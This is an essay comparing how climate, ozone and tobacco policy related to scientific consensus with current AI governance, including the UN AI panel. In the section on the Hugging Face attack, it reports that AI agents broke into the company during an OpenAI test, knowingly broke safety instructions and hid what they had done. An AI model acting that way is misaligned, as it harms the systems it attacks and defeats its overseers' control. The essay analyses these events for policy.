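Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Singapore Consensus an agreement on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". It came out of a conference in April 2025, and a new edition followed a second conference in May 2026. The new edition's contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Few other documents on AI safety have contributors from so many rival American and Chinese companies.

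It covers ways of assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. They also want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

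It is easier to agree on research priorities than on risks. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent can both want better tests. Rival companies can also share much of this research without giving away anything that earns them money. The Singapore Consensus therefore doesn't show that researchers are close to agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

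Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Scientific disagreement was not the obstacle to preventing incidents like those, which bears on whether the world should wait for agreement before acting.

### The UN panel and its first report

The UN's scientific panel on AI took less time to set up than the IPCC did. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July, 22 months after the recommendation. The IPCC's first report came almost five years after the Villach conference.

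The members serve three-year terms, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. Some members work or have worked for AI companies. Joëlle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business.

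The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its task is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report represents a "broad consensus among its members", but no member has to endorse every point, and readers can't tell which of the 40 members object to which sentences. This is a weaker commitment than the IPCC's, whose summaries have the explicit consent of every government at the approval session.

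Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement is hard to reconcile with the task of documenting disagreement, and it could lead the panel to repeat the IPCC's mistake with the ice sheets.

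The report handles disagreement well in places. It lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the risk that AI helps terrorists start a pandemic. It explains that productivity forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create, so readers know which evidence to look for next.

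Elsewhere the panel is too quick to reconcile conflicting results. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel reads the difference as evidence that the technology has different effects in different institutions. That could be right, but an average across all ages could also hide an effect limited to young workers.

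The panel's executive summary says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept this, since neither group has such a guarantee, but it doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is. The summary also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could refer to a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2.

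The panel could show governments how far its 40 appointed experts disagree, which the phrase "broad consensus" hides. Each member could anonymously give a probability for each of a few precisely defined outcomes, and the panel could publish all the answers with the main reasons for the high and low ones. The members would not need to agree, though the results would not be a reliable estimate of the risk.

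### A brief on the Hugging Face attack

Ten days after the report came out, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel published a separate brief on the attack on 21 September, a little over two months after Hugging Face disclosed it. The panel took about as long to assess this one incident as the IPCC allows for a single round of review. Working this quickly meant releasing the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York.

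The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

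OpenAI's own account of the alerts and warning signs its staff missed supports the first lesson well. The second is only partly supported. Agents did knowingly break the rules, but they may still have been pursuing their assigned tasks if, as the outside investigators think, they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Only OpenAI's evidence supports the claim about training.

Bengio said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents attacked a real company, but the attack began during a test that OpenAI was running with some safeguards switched off. That matters for estimating how often ordinary AI products would behave this way.

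### What scientists know and what they extrapolate

On the day the brief came out, several panel members spoke at an event alongside the General Assembly. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP report, describes how they responded to warnings from former employees of AI companies. One of these former employees, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, had said that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

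Barral said that investing in fear was "not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if either killer robots were coming or nothing much mattered. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree.

None of this is evidence that the danger is small. Barral and Ressa were objecting to a way of talking about the danger, and Barral's employer sells AI. The panel didn't use especially calm language that day either, writing in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

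Bengio's distinction between what scientists know and what they extrapolate is more useful. Scientists know that agents broke into Hugging Face and that many of the agents recognised they weren't supposed to. They are extrapolating when they say that more capable agents will one day do something similar and that nobody will be able to stop them. A reader who doubts that prediction has no reason to dismiss the evidence about the break-in.

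But some extrapolations are much better than others. The Charney group's estimate of climate sensitivity was also an extrapolation, but it deserved more trust than a guess because others could check each step. An AI panel that follows Bengio's advice would therefore also have to say which of its extrapolations others can check step by step, and at which step the experts disagree.

### Should there be an IPCC for AI?

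France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC in 2018, before the current alarm about AI. Two years later it became the Global Partnership on AI, which has shaped debate much less than its founders hoped. Hassabis and Chatonsky later called for something similar, though the UN panel was about to publish its first report when Chatonsky did so in June 2026.

The current UN panel on AI gives governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. The General Assembly appoints its members, but the UN does not review or approve its findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a larger role for governments, with an advisory council of 40 states alongside an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups. The UN created the expert panel without such a council.

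One reason not to copy the IPCC is the pace of change. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If m is the number of months between reports and d is the doubling time in months, the growth between one report and the next is

2^(m/d)

With yearly reports, the tasks would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 between reports. With reports every six months, as Chatonsky suggests, they would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Over an eight-year cycle like the IPCC's last one, they would grow more than 13,000-fold even at the slower rate. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but an eight-year assessment would still be useless for describing current systems.

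Some findings in an assessment age more slowly than this. The list of models that can break into a company's servers may change in months, but the finding that systems learn to exploit badly chosen rewards has stood for about a decade. A panel could update its account of capabilities every few months and assess slower-moving questions every two or three years. The UN panel has begun to do this with its briefs. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

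AI could also speed up assessment by searching and summarising papers. Buck and colleagues, who considered this for the IPCC, warn that the IPCC produces more than a summary. Hundreds of scientists and officials reach a shared view by arguing over the text, and they would miss that process if AI wrote the text for them.

Secrecy is a harder problem. IPCC authors assess published research, and most of the important measurements come from public weather stations, ships and satellites. The companies that build frontier AI own the most important evidence about it. The UN panel says that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A panel that can read only what companies release may give official authority to evidence those companies have selected.

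Secrecy is a reason to involve a few governments in an AI panel, although it is also often presented as a reason to involve none, since companies are unlikely to send trade secrets to 193 states. An expert panel can't force a company to hand over its training records, but the company's home government can pass a law that requires it. Inspectors from that government, or from an independent body it trusts, could examine the records and give the panel their findings without revealing the secrets.

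Rivalry between states is the strongest reason not to copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval. American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, and either government could block any sentence it thought would hold its companies back. Oil exporters had similar motives at the IPCC but could only slow it down, partly because the evidence was public and anyone could see what they were objecting to. Objections about AI would be harder to expose if the evidence were secret.

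The General Assembly excluded military AI, the area of most intense rivalry, from the UN panel's work, and the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. But the Fudan University commentary praises the report for moving the debate from competing opinions to shared evidence, and notes that it covers China's openly available models. One university's approval is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation, but it suggests that people in China don't see the panel's work as a purely Western project.

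Governments could promise to answer each of the panel's reports in writing within a few months, saying which findings they accept, which they dispute, and on what evidence. This would provide some of the benefit of IPCC approval without giving governments a veto, since the panel could publish without waiting for them. A government that had accepted a finding would find it awkward to deny it later, and any refusal to answer would be public.

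## Case histories: whether policy waited for consensus

Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate, so the treaty did not depend on scientists agreeing that people were warming the planet. Agreement was also not enough to bring emissions down, since they kept rising long after scientists had settled the question. The ozone and tobacco cases suggest that the cost of acting mattered more than scientific certainty.

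### Three climate treaties

Delegates adopted the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) in New York on 9 May 1992. The latest IPCC report, from 1990, had said that the warming so far could be largely natural, so the treaty relied on theory instead. Its preamble expresses concern that rising greenhouse gases "will result on average in an additional warming of the Earth's surface", a prediction that doesn't depend on whether the warming has begun. The IPCC had said in 1990, in very similar words, that it was certain of this prediction. Governments therefore had a consensus behind them in 1992, but it was the consensus on physics that Charney's group had described 13 years earlier.

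In Article 3 of the UNFCCC, governments agreed that they should not postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm just because scientists were not fully certain. The same sentence says that climate policies should be cost-effective, which left governments plenty of room to argue.

The table pairs each of the three main climate treaties with the IPCC's latest statement at the time on the cause of warming. The last column gives carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in the year of the treaty, in billions of tonnes.

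| Treaty | Latest IPCC statement | What countries promised | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention, 1992 | Could be largely natural (1990) | Rich countries would aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 | 22.5 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Discernible human influence (1995) | Rich countries would cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | 24.4 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Humans extremely likely the dominant cause (2013) | Every country would set its own target | 35.4 |

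The 1992 promise was not binding. Green Left, an Australian newspaper, reported at the time that 155 nations had signed the treaty, and that the IPCC's 1994 assessment found the treaty's guidelines would not stop greenhouse gases from building up. To hold concentrations steady, even at twice their level then, countries would have to cut emissions well below 1990 levels. Scientists could already calculate this while they still disagreed about whether the warming had appeared.

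Kyoto's limits were legally binding, but only on rich countries. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was about fairness and cost, so senators could vote for it whether or not they accepted the science. The United States never ratified the protocol. The countries that stayed in met their targets, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry, while emissions grew quickly in China and other countries without targets.

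By 2015 the IPCC had very little doubt about the cause of global warming. Yet the Paris Agreement, adopted that year, is weaker than Kyoto in one respect, because a country that misses its own emissions target breaks no legal obligation. That is partly why the agreement covers nearly every country. The three climate treaties therefore did not become steadily stricter as scientific certainty grew.

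### Emissions after agreement

According to the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), fossil emissions rose 70 per cent, from 22.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 38.6 billion in 2024. Adding up its yearly figures shows that 58 per cent of the fossil carbon dioxide released since 1850 was released in 1990 or later. Half of the total since 1850 came after the IPCC's cautious statement of 1995, and about a third after its much firmer one of 2007.

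Stainforth and Brzezinski, in *More than half of all CO2 emissions since 1751*, treat 1990 as the last date at which policymakers could reasonably claim not to know about the danger. That date is fair given the theory, though a little harsh given the observations. But even counting from 1995, governments have overseen as much CO2 pollution since then as in the whole industrial age before.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. (This figure subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement reabsorbs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38.6 billion above.) CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not have fallen at all. Part of the reason for the projected fall is the war in Iran, which made oil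 expensive. Emissions also dropped when the Soviet Union dissolved, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the Covid pandemic, but later rose to new highs each time. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) quotes the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré as expecting a rebound "when the oil tensions go away".

These figures don't show that the treaties or the science achieved nothing, because nobody knows what emissions would have been without them. Growth in total emissions, including those from deforestation, slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before last to 0.3 per cent a year in the last one. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the previous decade. Solar power, wind power and electric cars now meet about two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Climate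 policy helped make them cheap, so scientific agreement probably contributed indirectly. But emissions growth slowed mainly once the alternatives were affordable, a decade or more after the IPCC had settled the cause of warming.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Ozone is the case people usually cite to show that governments can act quickly. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, ozone was not on the agenda of the UN's first major environment conference, in Stockholm in 1972. Two years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks about 99 per cent of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021).

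CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use. It also meant that they survived long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Then two reactions repeat:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and is left unchanged. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before something else removes it.

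The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, although nobody had measured a loss of ozone. The idea that CFCs destroy ozone was still a hypothesis supported by laboratory chemistry. The ban was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. It did not cover refrigerators, where there was no good replacement for CFCs yet.

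The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists revised their figures for the speeds of the reactions. In 1984, the lower estimate would have seemed to justify waiting for a stable figure.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted such a hole. The models had left out reactions that release large amounts of active chlorine on the surface of icy clouds, which form in the cold of the polar winter. In 1985 these reactions were only one of several possible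 explanations, and some scientists thought changes in the winds or the sun's activity might have caused the hole.

Negotiations on cuts began in late 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. That month, research aircraft flying from southern Chile found that ozone was disappearing where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was abundant. Talbot writes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that data released after the signing confirmed a causal link that had been uncertain.

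Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades in the air and chlorine would have kept accumulating. The drafters had allowed for this by requiring regular reviews of the science. Governments met again in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Richard Benedick, who had led the American negotiating team, told the US Senate that the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90 as the evidence came in. He also credits the treaty with transforming entire industries within a few years (Benedick 2005).

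Consensus may still have mattered for ozone, since governments made their strictest cuts after scientists had settled the cause. By then, however, they had a working treaty, and tightening it took less than three years. If they had waited until 1988 to start negotiating, the complete ban would probably have come later.

### Why ozone was easier

A few chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American company DuPont, produced about a quarter of the supply. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies that expected to sell substitutes had less reason to fight a ban, and some had reason to want one.

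People could also picture the danger, because satellite maps showed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and skin cancer was familiar. The harm to people was still mostly a prediction, since no doctor could attribute a particular cancer to CFCs, but the damage to the ozone layer was measurable and large.

The treaty gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that few developing countries signed at first, but the protocol now has 197 parties. Smuggling was a serious problem in the 1990s, when CFCs were illegal in rich countries and still cheap elsewhere.

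Negotiators could also add different chemicals together. They gave each one a number, its ozone depletion potential, which compares the damage done by a tonne of it with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11:

total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone depletion potential)

Each tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and each tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, as 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes of the first and 50 of the second therefore had a total of 140. It could halve that total through whichever cuts were cheapest, and others could check the arithmetic.

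Finally, the treaty was easy to revise. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme at the time, called the approach "start and strengthen", according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. Members can speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a vote that binds everyone. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify, and ratification can be slow. An amendment that governments adopted in 1999 came into force only in 2002.

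Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the protocol to phase them down. Even so, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) argues that the treaty has delayed dangerous climate change, because CFCs also trap heat. It also credits citizens and companies that acted voluntarily.

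Even with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer is recovering slowly. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost eighty years after countries signed the treaty.

### Tobacco: proof long before the treaty

Scientists agreed early about the harm of tobacco, but governments acted slowly. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. An American study that year reached the same conclusion. Larger studies then tracked people for years to see who fell ill. Official reports in Britain in 1962 and the United States in 1964 concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

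Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965. American packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and cigarette advertising ended on American television and radio in 1971. The first international treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, came in 2003, 53 years after the 1950 studies and 39 years after the American report.

Tobacco was a simpler problem than ozone or climate, so it is stronger evidence against the view that agreement produces action than it first appears. A country that discouraged smoking kept most of the benefit and did not need other countries to cooperate. But millions of voters were addicted, governments collected a lot of tobacco tax, and the companies fought hard. People also saw smoking as a private choice, and the cancers took decades to appear.

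The scientific reports helped reduce smoking, but the decline took more than half a century. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and around 11 per cent did by the early 2020s. Information, taxes and smoking bans in public places all contributed.

The table compares six of these measures.

| Measure | Had scientists settled the cause? | Did it require cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| US spray-can ban, 1978 | No | Yes |
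| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Not the cause of the hole | Yes |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | No | No |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Partly | Yes, from rich countries |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Yes, decades earlier | No, but it set rules on advertising and packaging |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Yes | No |

The strictest of the six measures tended to threaten the least valuable products, and they did not have the firmest science behind them. Six measures are too few to establish a rule, and firmer science did lead to tighter limits on CFCs after 1987. But these cases suggest asking how much a proposed AI policy would cost, and who would bear that cost, before asking how many experts agree with it.

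### What governments have done about AI

Governments have not waited for AI researchers to agree either. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest rules are for developers of models that count as a systemic risk, who have to test those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU can fine companies that don't comply.

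The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) call thresholds like this an "initial filter" in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and regulators can estimate that power before they know exactly what a model can do.

In the United States, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report incidents. Illinois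 has also passed a law on frontier AI.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November.

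None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become. Most require developers to disclose, test and report, and in that respect they resemble the Vienna Convention of 1985 or the climate convention of 1992. We can't tell from the texts whether the laws will turn out like the Vienna Convention, which led to binding cuts in two years, or like the climate convention, which did not.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a stricter bill, which would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules and would ban superintelligence outright. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported the idea and 25 per cent opposed it, with 63 per cent of Republicans in favour. That is surprisingly broad support for a proposal from two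 left-wing politicians, but it is easier to support a pause in a poll than to accept the lost jobs and investment that opponents would blame on it.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty stricter than any current law but more flexible than a ban. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the science of testing AI is immature, and that the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

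When a safety test of an AI model is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether the developer can proceed. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would convince nearly anyone that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require the developer to provide strong evidence that a model is safe. An inconclusive test would therefore let the developer proceed under Righetti's approach but not under theirs. Because the tests can show so little either way, the choice between these approaches may decide more cases than the test results do. The 1992 climate convention leans toward Miotti and Wasil's approach in principle, but governments have hardly held oil companies to that standard.

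### What AI shares with ozone and with climate

AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting CFCs did. A small number of companies build the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which was also true of CFCs. A government can bring together the heads of the leading American AI companies, as the White House did in September, but it could not realistically negotiate with everyone who burns petrol.

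The number of producers may not stay small, because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as algorithms improve. If the amount needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ after five years to cover equally capable models, and many more companies could afford that much computing. The cost of building a CFC factory never fell 32-fold in five years. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it, whereas a government can close a factory.

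Regulators would have to keep revising the threshold, so a treaty whose changes took years to ratify would not work. An AI treaty would need the flexibility of the Montreal Protocol even more than the protocol did. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months.

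AI also lacks an equivalent of ozone depletion potential. Ozone negotiators argued about how fast to cut, but they all counted a tonne of CFC-11 the same way. For AI, calculations are easy to count, but they are a rough measure of a model's capability, not of the harm it will do. The thresholds Scholefield's team found in proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

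The biggest difference between AI and the ozone case is that highly capable AI has no substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a less capable model can't do a scientist's work. For now, limiting capability means giving up some of the benefits, as cutting fossil fuels did before clean energy became cheap. Safer designs might eventually provide a substitute, and if they performed as well, ozone would become a much better precedent.

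In this respect AI looks more like climate change than ozone depletion. Companies and governments expect AI to affect most of the economy, and investors have put enormous sums into it. A country that restrains itself may lose some growth, while other countries share the benefit of a lower risk. Military rivalry makes this worse than it was for carbon dioxide, because a government may also fear losing a war.

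### The trouble with famous cases

These histories can support almost any lesson, depending on which case and dates one chooses. People who say that governments fixed the ozone problem in two years are counting from the 1985 report of the hole. Counting from Molina and Rowland's paper, it took 13 years to sign the protocol and 22 to reach the rich countries' deadline for ending CFCs. The tobacco case can give a figure of 53 years.

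The European Environment Agency assembled a larger set of cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a pair of reports published in 2001 and 2013. Many of the delays were very long. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Cases like these show that waiting for proof can be disastrous. They can't show how often early warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose warnings that had proved correct.

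The second report does look at false alarms. It examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless, and agreed in only four. In one, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. In another, American products containing the sweetener saccharin carried cancer warnings for more than twenty years because of a reaction in rats that doesn't occur in people.

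Finding only four false alarms among 88 cases doesn't mean that 95 per cent of alarms are justified. Many of the other cases were set aside because the science was still unsettled, because governments had never actually regulated the supposed danger, or because the real complaint was that regulation had created a different risk. The list also came from critics of regulation, so it leaves out forgotten warnings.

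A fairer test would take every serious warning scientists made in a given year and track what happened after each one. For 1976, the list would include CFCs, carbon dioxide and swine flu. Swine flu looked like the most urgent of the three that year, and the government that acted on it fastest turned out to be wrong.

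## Industry conduct and public belief

Companies that sold or burned fossil fuels paid for campaigns to make climate science look less certain than it was. The campaigns probably did little to slow agreement among scientists, but they helped confuse the public and delay laws. AI looks different so far, because several heads of AI companies are themselves warning of catastrophe, and most Americans are already worried even though experts are divided.

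### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its executives about global warming as early as 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how good the company's science was. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of future temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the company had built or run itself, usually with academics.

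Ten of the 16 projections matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Twelve matched once Supran's team allowed for differences between the greenhouse heating the scientists had assumed and the actual heating. The average projection was 0.20 °C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19 °C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

The team also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming at all:

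skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection / typical error of a no-warming forecast)

The score measures how much smaller a projection's error is than the error of a forecast of no warming. If the projection is typically wrong by 0.1 °C and the no-warming forecast by 0.4 °C, the score is 75 per cent. Exxon's models averaged 72 per cent, and the academic and government models averaged 69 per cent. The three scenarios that James Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming.

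Company scientists also estimated when the human effect on climate would stand out from natural variation. Their middle estimate, across 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a discernible human influence in 1995.

In public the company sounded much less sure. Its strategy, according to a 1988 memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

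Emphasising uncertainty was sometimes honest. In 1988 nobody could show that humans had caused the warming so far, and Exxon's scientists expected such proof to take another decade or so. But they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. In 2004 the company still claimed that uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. By then this claim contradicted its own research, and the IPCC had concluded three years earlier that humans were "likely" the main cause.

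Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so their judgement of the company's motives may call for some caution. The temperature comparison is safer to rely on because it uses standard methods and others can repeat it.

Exxon didn't hide its results from other scientists. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, and Supran's team concludes that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists, but no more. Publishing every memo in 1985 would have embarrassed Exxon but taught climatologists little about the climate.

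### The campaign against climate policy

Oil companies, electric utilities, carmakers and other manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, found that the coalition contested climate science, paid for economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians. According to Grist's *How the global climate coalition derailed climate action*, its budget was between $500,000 and $2 million a year.

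Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…* (2019) describes Robert Brulle's finding that electric utilities, as well as oil companies, were highly influential in the network of groups opposing climate action. Brulle thinks these groups organised in response to Hansen's testimony in 1988 and the founding of the IPCC the same year. If he is right, the opposition began once governments looked likely to act, long before scientists had agreed on the cause of warming.

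In a primer drafted in 1995, the coalition's own technical advisers accepted that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and judged the contrarian theories unconvincing. The coalition dropped the section on those theories before it circulated the primer. In 1996 it accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" because Ben Santer had revised the chapter on the causes of warming, although he had done so in response to reviewers and governments, as the IPCC's procedures required.

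Much of the campaign was about money rather than science. In its first year the Global Climate Coalition commissioned a study of the cost to Americans of cutting carbon emissions by 20 per cent within a decade. In 1997 industry groups spent about $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Someone who accepted every IPCC finding could have agreed with that slogan. In its mission statement, quoted in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, the coalition combined the economic and scientific arguments by claiming that existing evidence did not support measures aimed solely at reducing emissions.

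The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. State Department briefing notes from 2001 told an official to thank the coalition's members because Bush had rejected the treaty partly on their advice. The notes are good evidence that the coalition had access to the administration, but they may overstate its influence, since officials sometimes flatter their guests.

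Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method back to tobacco in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Harvard Magazine's *Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes takes on climate-change skeptics* summarises their account, in which industry-funded campaigns misled the media about smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and then climate change. They found the same few physicists in several of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had run a research programme for a tobacco company and later wrote the letter that accompanied the Oregon Petition. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his allies acted mainly out of hostility to government regulation, not for the money.

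### Who was slowed down

The campaigns probably did little to delay agreement among scientists. Hardly any published papers rejected a human cause, even when the campaigns were at their height. In private estimates, which were not meant to influence the public, Exxon's scientists still did not expect the human effect to be detectable until about 2000. The wait was mostly due to the noisy climate record.

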